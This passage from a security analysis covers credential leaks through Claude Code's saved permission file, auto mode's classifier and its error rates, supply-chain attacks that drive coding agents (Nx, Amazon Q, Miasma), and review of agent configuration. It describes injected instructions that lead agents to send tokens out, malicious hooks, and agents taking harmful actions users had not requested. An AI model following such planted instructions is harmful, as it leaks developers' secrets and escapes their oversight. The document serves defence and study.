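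Claude Code tries to keep the file out of git. When it first writes the file in a repository, it adds the file to a list of exclusions in the developer's own git settings. It doesn't add it to the project's `.gitignore`, the list that travels with the repository. Cornelißen describes three situations in which this protection fails:

- The folder becomes a git repository only later.
- Somebody copies the project to another computer, which lacks the exclusion.
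- Git already tracks the file, in which case exclusions no longer apply and each new approval goes into the tracked copy.

The agent may also help publish the file. The security company Apiiro traced the file's history in 1,105 affected repositories and found that in 539 of them, a commit listing Claude as co-author had changed it. Apiiro takes this to mean that Claude often commits the file itself. The co-author line shows that Claude took part in the commit, but not whether Claude or the developer decided to include the file. Cornelißen adds that Claude Code's instructions for making commits warn the model about `.env` and `credentials.json`, but not about its own settings file.

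The file collects more approvals the longer someone uses Claude Code. Apiiro found a secret in one in ten files larger than 8 KB, but in fewer than one in 500 files smaller than 500 bytes. Of the 16 coding agents Apiiro compared, it found that only Claude Code saves complete approved commands in a project file by default. The program saves the commands, not the model, so a newer model doesn't prevent this. Apiiro reproduced the behaviour with Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1.

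### Lakera's search of npm and Apiiro's search of GitHub

Lakera, an AI security company, looked for the settings file on npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. npm builds a package from the project folder and includes `.claude/` by default. Lakera's scanner checked about 46,500 new and updated packages and found the file in 428 of them. 33 of those files, in 30 packages, contained credentials. Some were tokens for publishing to npm, which a thief could use to release altered versions of the owner's packages.

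Apiiro searched public GitHub repositories from 1 to 3 November 2026 and reported 2,539 distinct secrets in 1,994 repositories. The table uses the breakdown in IT Post's *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表* (2026). The 426 in the third row is the total minus the first two rows.

| Where the secrets were | What Apiiro found | Distinct secrets |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Current copies of the local settings file | 1,122 of 104,185 files contained a secret | 1,379 |
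| Older versions of that file in git history | 509 repositories | 734 |
| Shared settings, agent transcripts and similar files | Included 298 shared settings files with a secret | 426 |
| Total | 1,994 repositories | 2,539 |

Press reports differ mainly because some confuse files with secrets. There were 1,379 secrets in 1,122 local settings files and another 1,160 elsewhere, for a total of 2,539. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) gives 1,122 as the number of secrets in the settings files, which would make the total only 2,282.

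The total also includes some secrets that leaked in other ways, although Smith (2026), in *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub*, attributes the whole total to one choice in the approval prompt. Agent transcripts record conversations, so a secret can appear in one without anybody saving an approval. The count most closely tied to that choice is 2,113, the sum of the first two rows.

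About 1.1% of the settings files on GitHub contained a secret, compared with 7.7% of those on npm. However, Lakera and Apiiro counted different things. For example, Lakera included test passwords for local development accounts, which Apiiro's stricter definition would probably have excluded. The npm percentage is also based on only 33 files.

UpGuard assumed that developers published their settings because the files contained no credentials. If Apiiro's rate also applies to UpGuard's sample, about 200 of the 18,470 files contained a secret.

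Of the 1,379 secrets Apiiro found, 501 could open a database directly, according to Blanco's *Claude Code guarda comandos con credenciales en el proyecto* (2026). These were 379 database passwords and 122 service keys for Supabase, a hosted database service. The files belonged to 63 organisations as well as to individuals. Slashdot's *Claude Code's 'Don't Ask Again' File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) reports that the most serious finds included the owner password for a database of medical records.

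In half of the affected repositories, the secret had been public for at least 217 days. Deleting the file doesn't undo the leak, because the secret remains in git history and in other people's copies. Apiiro found the same secrets in 211 forks of 74 repositories. It recommends replacing every credential the file has ever held and then cleaning up the repository. Published npm packages are permanent too, so Lakera advises treating any credential in one as compromised from the day of publication.

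### How each team decided that a secret was real

Apiiro counted a value as real if it matched the format of a known provider's keys (636 did) or was a password or token for a publicly reachable server (743 were). These criteria exclude obvious placeholders, but they don't show that a credential still works, and Apiiro did not try any of them. One organisation that Apiiro notified confirmed that its key had been live.

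Lakera's report doesn't describe any test of whether the exposed credentials worked. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) goes further by calling them "live credentials".

Truffle Security scanned a different collection of files, a snapshot of 224 million public repositories, and tested each suspected credential with the service that had issued it. *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) reports that 543,699 still worked in July 2026, and that half of those had been public for more than two years. A leaked credential's age is therefore no reason to assume it has stopped working. These results don't show how many of Apiiro's 2,539 secrets worked, since that depends on how many their owners had already replaced.

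Apiiro ran two widely used secret scanners on the 1,122 files. Gitleaks flagged 564 and TruffleHog flagged 643. Together they caught 907 files, or 81%, and missed 215. Scanners mostly recognise keys by their format, so they can miss a password in the middle of a command because it looks like an ordinary word. The true miss rate may be different, because Apiiro sells security products and used its own method to decide which files contained a secret.

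### Anthropic's answer

Users had reported the problem long before Apiiro did. One filed a bug report in August 2025, and a bot closed it in January 2026 after 60 days without activity. According to Apiiro, three more reports followed, and Anthropic replied to none of them.

Boris Cherny, Anthropic's head of Claude Code, responded on the discussion site Hacker News on 7 November 2026. Slashdot quotes him as saying that Claude Code had not removed secrets from saved commands, but that Anthropic was looking into how to prevent this. He mentioned basic secret scanning and having auto mode catch such cases. The company planned to build prototypes first and gave no date for a fix.

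Cherny also wrote that Claude Code automatically excludes the file from git when it creates it, "so in this case the files were manually created and checked in". But Claude Code may have created them, because the exclusion can fail in any of the three situations above. His advice to turn on secret scanning is sound, but Apiiro's test shows that a scanner can miss passwords inside commands. GitHub's own protection can miss them too, because it only blocks uploads containing credentials it recognises. Truffle Security found that 51.8% of the working credentials in its study were of a kind that GitHub's protection doesn't recognise.

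Cherny also called permission rules "old hat" and recommended auto mode instead. Auto mode prompts developers less often, so they have fewer chances to save a command containing a password. But it can still ask about a sensitive command. When a reader pointed out that the same leak could then happen, Cherny answered "good catch". Switching modes also doesn't remove passwords that are already in the file.

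### What the 93% approval rate shows

Developers save approvals because repeated prompts interrupt their work. People who see many prompts may also stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. A security professional writing for ironPeak describes glancing at each request "for half a second" before allowing it. The writer later found database passwords and API keys in a settings file that had ended up in a repository.

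Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts, which is the most commonly cited figure. In August 2026, Anthropic gave a newer figure of 97%. It doesn't explain how it calculated either one.

Neither figure measures how carefully people read. If a developer sees 1,000 prompts, 30 of them for dangerous commands, and refuses exactly those 30, the approval rate is 97%. The rate is also 97% if the developer refuses 30 harmless commands and approves every dangerous one. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but argues that such a high rate suggests many users approve by reflex. It points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents to them. But people may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so this is weak evidence about how well they judge risk.

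An experiment that Anthropic described in August 2026 tested this directly. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Anthropic then had auto mode judge the same commands. The table is calculated from Anthropic's published totals.

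| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed it |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Tester refused the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89%. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is better evidence of approval fatigue than the overall approval rate is.

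The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, with none of their own data or code at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. The commands were also chosen to be clearly dangerous, and a classifier may do worse on less obvious ones. The gap is still large enough to suggest that a person who approves prompts all day offers little protection.

### What auto mode reviews and what it skips

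Auto mode is Anthropic's main answer to approval fatigue. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), the company released it as a research preview in March 2026 and made it generally available in July. On 14 August, it became the starting mode for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, while Enterprise and API users still had to opt in. Developers who had already chosen another mode kept it.

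Auto mode's classifier reviews most shell commands, web requests, calls to external tools and file operations outside the project. Claude Code normally skips this review in three cases:

- The action uses a built-in tool that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files.
- The action edits an ordinary file inside the project, where the developer can review the change later through version control.
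- One of the developer's narrower allow rules already covers the action.

Old approvals still matter because of the third exception. Auto mode suspends the Python and Node.js rules that UpGuard counted, but Anthropic says its list of rules to suspend will inevitably be incomplete. Its published examples don't include `curl` or `git push`, so developers who move to auto mode should still delete broad rules for those commands.

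The classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. If it would block an action, the second stage reasons about it and makes the final decision. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't argue for an action. A separate check scans files, web pages and other tool results for hostile instructions and warns the agent if it finds any.

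By default, the classifier trusts only the repository the developer is working in. It has more than twenty rules about what to block, including deleting data irreversibly, searching for credentials and weakening security controls. Anthropic has since added a rule that the classifier should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside party, even if the user asks it to. Before an upload to git, the classifier checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted, a distinction that a list of approved domains can't make.

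When the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. A headless run stops instead.

### Auto mode's published error rates

Anthropic measured two kinds of error when it introduced auto mode, blocking a harmless action and allowing a dangerous one.

| Test | Error measured | After the first stage | After both stages |
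| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| 10,000 tool calls from Anthropic employees' work | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage greatly reduces unnecessary interruptions, but it also lets through more of the dangerous actions. The 17% figure is imprecise because it represents about nine of only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

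In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, asking Claude to clean up a pull request doesn't authorise it to overwrite the project's history, but the classifier may treat the request as permission. Clear, specific requests should therefore help prevent such mistakes.

Anthropic has changed the classifier since then. After a pilot with Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, the miss rate on Apollo's artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic cautions that these figures are not estimates of the miss rate in ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses.

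Another test had a more striking result but is weaker evidence of how well auto mode works. Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. But even in `bypassPermissions` mode, which runs without the classifier, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09%, so there was little left for auto mode to stop. The attacks had also been tuned against an older model, Opus 4.7, and might have worked better if adapted to the newer ones.

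The same test gives clearer evidence that a second model can help. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with Codex's own automatic reviewer. OpenAI updated that reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results, so the lower figure may be out of date.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions, the agent took serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested. But users chose their own modes and may have used them for different kinds of work, so the classifier may not account for the whole difference.

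Anthropic warns that auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. It also says that someone who carefully checks every action may be less safe after switching to auto mode. Developers can use auto mode for routine work and add ask rules for the few commands that could do the most damage, such as those that deploy software. Those rules still produce a prompt in auto mode, and people are more likely to read prompts when they see only a few.

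## Attacks in the wild that used coding agents

Most of the attacks described so far were demonstrations that researchers ran on their own machines with fake secrets. Since July 2025, attackers have also tried to use coding agents against real developers. In several of these cases, hostile code was running on the developer's machine before the agent became involved. That code could read files and open network connections by itself, so the agent didn't necessarily make the attack worse.

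An agent might help an attacker search the machine for secrets. Its configuration might also let malware run again after the first infection (persistence) or spread to other people who open the same project.

### The altered Amazon Q extension

In July 2025, an attacker put hostile code into the VS Code extension for Amazon Q Developer, Amazon's coding assistant. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), a GitHub token in the extension's build configuration had overly broad permissions. The attacker used it to commit code to the extension's public repository, and Amazon's release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0. CyberInsider dates the start of the attack to 13 July, ten days before AWS published its bulletin.

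JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025) describes malicious code in the extension that would have started Amazon Q's command-line agent and told it to wipe the user's machine and cloud resources. The attacker, who attempted destruction rather than theft, claimed to be exposing "AI security theater".

AWS inspected the code and found that a syntax error had stopped it from running, so it changed nothing in customers' environments. The company replaced the token, withdrew version 1.84.0 and released version 1.85.0.

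An extension can already run programs on the user's machine, so the attacker could have written the deletion commands directly. Using the agent would have saved the work of writing commands for each kind of system, but the model might have refused. Because the code never ran, nobody knows whether the agent would have complied.

### Nx and the search for secrets

A month later, the attack on Nx did reach its victims, and it is the best evidence of what an agent can add to malware. Nx is a build tool for JavaScript projects, and developers download its main package about 4 million times a week. On 26 August 2025, attackers began publishing altered versions to npm.

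Kurmi (2025), in *s1ngularity*, traces the attack to a GitHub workflow that could run text from a pull request's title as a command. The Nx team had removed the workflow from the main branch, but the attackers probably found it on an older branch. This workflow held no secrets, but it could start the team's publishing workflow, and the attackers took the npm token from there without needing a coding agent at any step.

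The altered package had an install script, which npm runs automatically during installation. On macOS and Linux, the script collected environment variables and the developer's GitHub and npm tokens, then uploaded them to a new public repository in the victim's own GitHub account. Some people ran the script without installing Nx themselves, because the Nx extension for VS Code had fetched the latest version. npm removed the altered versions of the main package about four hours after the first one appeared.

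The script also checked whether Claude Code, Gemini CLI or Amazon Q was installed. If so, it started the agent with approval prompts turned off and asked it to list files that might contain secrets. The script then uploaded the files itself.

The security company Wiz studied more than 1,000 of the 1,700 or more users whose secrets had leaked. The table gives the results from Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath*.

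| What the search needed | What happened |
| :--- | :--- |
| An installed agent | About half of the victims had one, most often Claude Code |
| A model willing to search | Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests; Gemini refused less often |
| Access to the rest of the machine | Gemini CLI's default folder limits stopped almost a quarter of its runs |
| Files worth stealing | Fewer than 100 distinct working secrets in more than 20,000 files |

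The AI search led to stolen files in under a quarter of cases. Many searches covered only Nx's own folder and produced 14 or 15 harmless files. Others failed because the user's account had no credit, an MCP server was misconfigured, or Claude Code still required the user to approve its most permissive mode. The attackers changed the request during the attack, but one version that described the search as an authorised security test led to refusals.

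The leaks contained more than 2,000 distinct working secrets, so the AI search probably contributed less than 5% of them. It mostly found keys for AI services and cloud platforms. An ordinary program could have found many of these, since the first request was largely a list of file names and patterns to look for.

The theft of the GitHub tokens, which the script had taken without using a coding agent, caused much more damage. Attackers used the tokens to make public more than 6,700 private repositories belonging to at least 480 accounts. Almost 90% of the tokens still worked more than a day after GitHub had removed the repositories containing the leaked data.

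Kurmi calls the Nx attack the first known case of malware using developers' AI command-line tools. The method's novelty made it seem more important than it was, since restricting the agents would have protected few of the victims' secrets. Waiting before installing new releases would have been more effective. StepSecurity, which published Kurmi's analysis, offers a check that by default blocks package versions less than two days old. The altered versions of Nx were available for only hours, so the check would have blocked them.

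### Start-up hooks in malicious npm packages

In May 2026, attackers published npm packages that included a Claude Code hook. OSV's *MAL-2026-3648* (2026) describes three packages from one account. SafeDep's *Malicious npm Packages Backdoor Claude Code Sessions* counts five from two accounts, all published within an hour and containing the same program. The packages imitated real ones, including libraries for Supabase and Microsoft services, and the attack relied on developers installing the wrong one.

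The program ran during installation, before Claude Code was involved. According to the OSV record, it collected environment variables and data from the home directory. Google's security team later added that the package belonged to a campaign called IronWorm, whose malware steals credentials and cryptocurrency wallets. The malware spreads using stolen GitHub and npm credentials and hides on Linux with a rootkit, which conceals running programs from the user. Neither account gives the number of victims.

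The hook was meant to run the same program at the start of each Claude Code session. SafeDep argues that this could continue for days or weeks, whereas the install script runs only once. Datadog Security Labs writes that the hooks ran whenever a developer reopened an affected project.

The problem with this explanation is that Claude Code reads hooks from the settings of the project it opens, but npm places a package's files in a subfolder of `node_modules`. SafeDep itself tells defenders to look for the hook there. The hook would therefore normally take effect only if the developer started Claude Code inside the package's folder or the settings file ended up in the main project. SafeDep mentions that somebody could copy it there, but doesn't report that the malware did so.

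No source describes a real session in which the hook ran, so whether it helped the program persist is unproven. The program already had the developer's full access, so it could also have set itself to restart in other ways.

Another package, claude-cup, made more use of hooks. According to OSV's *MAL-2026-5789* (2026), it searched every user's home directory for credentials when first run, and again on every Claude Code tool call once its hooks were in place. Repeating the search could catch credentials the developer added later. A background program could also repeat the search, but the hooks made it part of the agent's normal activity.

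### Contagious Interview and editor tasks

Attackers can get the same effect through a code editor. Microsoft (2026) describes Contagious Interview, a campaign active since at least December 2022, in which attackers pose as recruiters for cryptocurrency or AI companies and ask developers to download and run a coding exercise.

In recent attacks that Microsoft found on its customers' systems, the developer opens the project in VS Code, which asks whether to trust its author. If the developer agrees, VS Code automatically runs a task defined in the project. The task installs a backdoor, a program that gives the attackers remote control. The attackers then steal API tokens, cloud credentials, signing keys, cryptocurrency wallets and password manager data.

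The attack doesn't require a coding agent. Trend Micro says the task can spread to other developers when someone commits the project's editor configuration along with its code. Attackers who already had remote access also added hostile code to victims' repositories and rewrote the git history to hide the change.

A Claude Code start-up hook works much like this editor task, since both let a project run a command once the user has trusted the project. The campaign began before today's coding agents, although Microsoft describes the use of editor tasks as a recent change. The technique doesn't depend on AI, but agents have given attackers more programs that will run a project's start-up commands.

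Microsoft recommends a disposable environment for interview exercises, as Datadog Security Labs does for unfamiliar projects in general.

### Miasma

Miasma is a worm, malware that copies itself from one victim to the next. It used altered packages, editor tasks and agent configuration. Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) traces the company's infection to a malicious VS Code extension, which compromised a GitHub account. On 29 May 2026, the attackers used that account to put malicious code into 32 packages and to alter configuration files so that they would infect other developers who opened the folders containing them.

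Tenable instead attributes the campaign to a developer's password or token that other malware had stolen seven weeks earlier. Red Hat's explanation is more reliable for its own breach because the company investigated the affected accounts and machines. Red Hat found that none of its product builds had used the altered packages.

The packages worked without a coding agent. According to Snyk's *Miasma supply chain attack* (2026), an install script stole credentials and tried to spread to other packages the victim could publish. On 3 June, the attackers published another 57 altered packages and began adding files directly to GitHub repositories.

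SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* describes five ways in which those files could start the same credential-stealing program.

| Changed file | What starts the program | Coding agent needed |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Claude Code settings | A hook when a session starts | Yes, but not its model |
| Gemini CLI settings | A hook when a session starts | Yes, but not its model |
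| Cursor rules file | The model follows an instruction to run it | Yes, including its model |
| VS Code tasks file | VS Code opens the folder | No |
| `package.json` | A developer or build server runs the tests | No |

SafeDep warns that opening an affected project in Claude Code or VS Code runs the program with no further action from the developer. This is true for developers who trusted the project before the attack and then downloaded the latest changes. Their earlier approval still applied, so the trust prompt gave little protection to the people most likely to work on the project. The warning is too broad for an unfamiliar project, because both tools normally ask for trust first.

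The attackers apparently used stolen GitHub tokens to spread the files. SafeDep found the same change in five of one maintainer's repositories within 49 seconds, which suggests that the process was automated. A search of GitHub found 123 repositories containing the hooks for both Claude Code and Gemini CLI. The true number was probably higher, because the search covered only each repository's default branch. SafeDep could not confirm how the attackers first gained access to the maintainer's account.

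The hooks were meant to get the worm from a repository onto another developer's machine, where it could steal a token and copy itself to more repositories. The VS Code task and the altered test command could also get it there without an agent, so the agent files gave the worm more chances to run, especially on machines where nobody used VS Code or ran the tests.

Pires, Zi and colleagues report in *Miasma worm targets Microsoft, compromises 73 GitHub repositories* that on 5 June, attackers added similar files to Microsoft's Azure/durabletask repository and backdated the change to 2020. SafeDep reports that the attackers used a token stolen from a real Microsoft contributor. OpenSourceMalware reports that someone had published three malicious versions of the project's Python package on 19 May, so the attackers also had an earlier route into the project.

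GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories after the June attack, according to The Hacker News (2026). They may not all have contained hostile files, and 404 Media's *Microsoft Hacked to Deliver Malware to Claude and Gemini Users* describes the exact extent of the breach as unclear. The shutdown also disrupted projects that had not been attacked. Many other teams' build workflows stopped working because they used a component from one of the disabled repositories.

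Miasma posted stolen credentials in public GitHub repositories that the attackers created. SafeDep found one account with more than 200 of these repositories, which is strong evidence that the thefts succeeded. But the repositories don't show whether the victims had installed an altered package, opened a folder in VS Code or started a coding agent, so the number of infections caused by agent configuration is unknown.

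On 9 June, someone published what they claimed was the worm's full source code. Dataminr reports that this code targeted 15 coding agents, up from the three in SafeDep's analysis. The increase shows that attackers consider agents worth targeting, but not that the method works well. Adding another configuration file takes so little effort that attackers might do it even if it rarely infected anyone.

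### Agent-assisted and ordinary malware

The table compares what the attackers wanted from the agent with what ordinary malware could have done.

| Incident | Intended use of the agent | Ordinary alternative | Evidence that the agent helped |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Amazon Q | Delete files and cloud resources | Deletion commands in the extension | None; the code failed |
| Nx | Search for secrets | A search by file name | Fewer than 100 working secrets |
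| MAL-2026-3648 | Persistence | Another program that starts automatically | No reported session in which the hook ran |
| Miasma | Spread to developers who open a project, and persistence | VS Code tasks and altered test commands | Hooks found in many repositories; infections through them not counted |

Wiz argues that AI can make malware more flexible and harder to detect, but also less reliable, because more conditions must hold for it to work. Hooks avoid much of this unreliability because the model can't refuse them and they run without credit on the user's AI account.

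According to Endor Labs, malware in one npm campaign added a hostile MCP server to the configuration of tools such as Claude Code and Cursor, and used it for prompt injection. Because this change could outlast the package, an attacker could keep using the agent long after the package was removed, but only if the model followed the injected instructions.

Attackers have had clearer success with agents they control. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) describes an attacker who broke into an organisation's cloud systems and set up several AI agents there, which compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours. The attacker supplied the agents and their instructions, so the permission settings on developers' agents offered no protection.

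## What a review of configuration files can and cannot establish

Several of these attacks left traces in project files, such as an unexpected hook or an instruction to run a program. In a configuration review, a person or a scanner looks for such traces in the project's settings, instruction files, hooks and server definitions before an agent starts. The review takes little effort and can prevent a theft, but its results are easy to overinterpret. A file that could lead an agent to leak a token doesn't show that any agent has leaked one, or that the file's author intended a leak.

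### Two checks on one repository

Suppose a developer receives a repository for a small web service. Its shared Claude Code settings, in `.claude/settings.json`, contain a single rule:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": ["Bash(*)"]
  }
}
```

The instruction file, `CLAUDE.md`, explains how to build the service and run its tests. One line in the middle tells the agent to read the deployment token from `.env` before testing and post it to `metrics.example.net`.

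The reviewer first checks whether any setting approves actions in advance. Such settings include allow rules, permissive starting modes and approvals of MCP servers. Hooks also count because they run without a permission prompt. This repository's settings include `Bash(*)`, which Anthropic treats as equivalent to `Bash`, a rule that matches every shell command.

Next, the reviewer does a leak-path check to see whether an instruction joins a secret source to an outbound channel. The reviewer marks each place where the instruction file has the agent obtain a credential or send something, then looks for text that connects the two. In this case, a single line contains both steps and the connection between them.

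The two results matter more together, as with the pairs of secrets and channels counted earlier. The instruction directs the agent to post the token, and the allow rule lets it do so without the prompt that a developer in Manual mode would normally see. The rule would be careless even on its own, but nothing in the project would then direct the token anywhere.

### A deployment guide that triggers the same check

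Another project's instruction file contains this guide:

```markdown
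## Publishing a release

1. Read the deployment token from the `DEPLOY_TOKEN` variable.
2. Send the build to https://deploy.example.com/releases,
   with the token in the request header.
```

The guide also triggers the leak-path check, because it has the agent read a secret and send it to an outside address. This is harmless, because the deployment service issued the token and needs it to recognise the sender. A reviewer can't fix the false alarm by loosening the check, because the hostile line in the other repository has almost the same wording.

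The two files differ in whether the recipient is entitled to the token, but neither file contains that information. The reviewer has to find it elsewhere, for example by asking the deployment service whether it owns the address or by looking for the same address in the team's existing build workflow.

Asking whether the task needs the action also helps. *SkillSentry* (2026) applies this test to skills, which are folders of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. The system turns a skill off to see whether the skill was causing an effect, then checks whether the skill could do its advertised job without that effect. For example, publishing a release requires sending the token to the deployment service, but running the tests doesn't require sending it anywhere.

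Harmless text like this guide is a major cause of false alarms. In one *SkillGate* (2026) test, a scanner called ClawVet flagged 756 of 1,500 harmless files. *SkillGate* attributes such errors to pattern matching on ordinary content that contains security vocabulary.

### From a line in a file to a stolen token

A reviewer who finds the line in `CLAUDE.md` might make any of four claims about it, and each needs its own evidence.

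| Claim | Evidence that can establish it |
| :--- | :--- |
| The text is present | The file, at a recorded commit |
| The text takes effect | The agent's version, the file's location, the trust decision and the other settings that apply |
| The model would follow it | Repeated tests with the same agent, model and permission mode |
| The token left the machine | Network logs, the agent's session record, or the issuer's record of where someone used the token |

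Configuration review can establish that the text is present. The reviewer should note the exact commit, because the branch may change an hour later.

A reviewer can often also establish whether the text takes effect, but only by considering more than the file itself. Whether the `Bash(*)` rule takes effect depends mainly on the kind of session.

| Claude Code session | Effect of the project's `Bash(*)` rule |
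| :--- | :--- |
| Manual mode, in a trusted folder | Shell commands run without a prompt unless a deny or ask rule matches |
| Auto mode | Claude Code suspends the rule, and the classifier reviews the command |
| `bypassPermissions` mode | The rule adds nothing, because commands already run without asking |
| Headless run in Manual mode, in a folder nobody has trusted | The rule stays inactive |
| Any session in which an administrator allows only managed rules | Claude Code ignores the rule |

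Most interactive sessions now start in auto mode, so the most alarming line in this project's settings file would have no effect for many developers who open the project. A rule that allows every tool with a single asterisk looks even worse, but Claude Code skips it. A narrower rule that allows only `curl` looks less serious but could stay active. A scanner that ranks rules by how much they appear to permit would misjudge all three for these developers.

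The developer's own settings also affect what the agent can do. For example, a deny rule for `Bash` removes the shell tool from the model's context. Claude Code's `/permissions` command lists every active rule and the file it came from, which is easier than combining the files by hand. But using the command requires starting Claude Code in the project, which may run the project's code, so a reviewer should use a disposable environment.

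An instruction file takes effect only if the agent loads it. In Codex, for instance, a hostile line in `AGENTS.md` would not reach the model if the project also had an override file.

Reading the file cannot establish whether the model would follow the line, because attack success rates vary too much with the wording, the task and the agent. To test this, someone can plant a fake token, replace the address with that of a server they control, and run the same task many times. Even if every run is clean, the agent may still follow the instruction occasionally. If it did so 14% of the time, a set of 20 runs would all come out clean about 5% of the time.

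Testers also have to separate what an agent reports from what it does. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, ran skills in a sandbox and recorded the two separately. They looked for an instruction to send credentials in the skill's own files, and for the sending itself in the records of programs, files and network traffic. They didn't count an agent's report that it had refused to send credentials as evidence that the skill would have sent them.

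A model can follow an instruction without any data leaving the machine. In *You Told Me to Do It*, Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in README files, the introductory documents of software projects, and tested several agents. One agent, OpenDevin, found the target file and issued the correct command to copy it to another computer. The copy failed because OpenDevin's container blocked outgoing traffic.

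An investigator needs logs to establish that data leaked. Datadog Security Labs recommends watching for coding agents that start git, Python, Node.js or a shell from inside the project, particularly before the user's first prompt. Legitimate git and MCP activity can look the same, so the company advises considering several details together, such as the program's full path, its working folder and the time it started. An empty log is evidence that nothing leaked only if logging was on and covered the channel in question.

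### Intent needs separate evidence

None of these four claims establishes why someone wrote the line. That person might be a thief, a developer who copied a bad template, or a member of a security team testing its own staff. Truong-Le and colleagues told their system that a sensitive operation does not by itself establish malicious intent.

In *MaliciousSkillBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply a similar rule to data. They combined 13 public collections of skills and recorded intent, origin and evidence in separate fields. If a collection called a skill only "suspicious" or "vulnerable", they did not relabel it as malicious. They also left out 34 skills that some collections had labelled malicious and others harmless. If specialists with time to study a skill can disagree about whether it is malicious, a scanner's label shouldn't decide the question.

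Attempts at concealment, the same unusual line in unrelated repositories, and an address linked to earlier thefts are better evidence of intent than the name on the commit. The name is weak evidence because attackers can commit from stolen accounts, as those behind the Miasma worm did. They also backdated one of their changes.

### Code and text outside the inspected files

Datadog Security Labs offers a text search as a starting point for reviewers. It covers the configuration folders of Claude Code, Codex and VS Code, along with `.mcp.json`, workspace files and development container settings. It looks there for words that often accompany automatic execution, including "hooks", "command", "env" and "PATH", and for settings that run something when a folder opens. Datadog describes the matches as places to investigate and warns that finding none doesn't show that a repository is safe.

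The search would find nothing in the invented repository because its list of words doesn't include "permissions" or "allow", and it doesn't look in `CLAUDE.md`. These omissions fit Datadog's purpose, which was to find code that runs before the first prompt. But a reviewer who used the search for a general inspection would miss both of the repository's problems.

Environment settings are hard to search for because a harmless-looking value can determine which program runs. If a project changes PATH, as in Datadog's test, the reviewer also has to check the folders it names for ordinary-looking files with the same name as a system tool. Other variables affect only Python or Node.js and do nothing until one of those programs starts.

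A review can also miss code that a configuration file names only indirectly. A hook may run a script that runs something else. Text can be indirect in the same way. Kao and colleagues gave six language models a README file and asked whether it was safe. When the hostile instruction was in the file itself, GPT-4o and o3 each flagged 90% of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet flagged 80%. When the file only linked to the instruction, no model flagged more than 30%. These models are old now, but a newer one would also miss the linked instruction if it were given only the README.

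A review of a repository's files can't find text that is stored elsewhere. *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026), published in June 2026 by 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI systems, demonstrates this. The researchers asked Claude Code to get a newly downloaded project running. The project's software stopped with an error message that named a setup command, and Claude Code ran the command, as a developer probably would. The setup script then fetched a value from a DNS record, part of the system that matches internet names to addresses, and ran that value as a command. This gave the researchers remote control of the machine under the developer's account.

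Neither the pre-approval check nor the leak-path check would flag this attack, because it didn't depend on a project setting that approved actions and its instructions didn't mention a secret. The researchers could also change the fetched command at any time without changing the repository, so an earlier review might no longer apply.

A reviewer who opened the script in the repository could object that it ran text fetched from elsewhere, even without knowing what the text would be. Hall and Engelbrecht write that no scanner would ever catch the payload and no human reviewer would see it, which is true of the final command but too strong for the attack as a whole. They don't give the permission mode or the number of attempts, so their demonstration shows that the attack can work but not how often. They propose that agents show users what a setup command will run, including the contents of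 its scripts and anything those scripts fetch.

Hidden characters are in the repository, but a reviewer may not see them. In *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) generated hostile skills and kept those that worked when a real agent ran them. Of the generated skills that concealed their instructions in comments, invisible characters or look-alike letters, 62.5% worked, compared with 89.7% of those whose whole apparent purpose disguised the instruction. Concealment therefore made an attack less likely to work, but it helped skills evade simple scanners. Cisco's Skill Scanner, used without a language model, caught fewer than 21% of the skills with concealed instructions.

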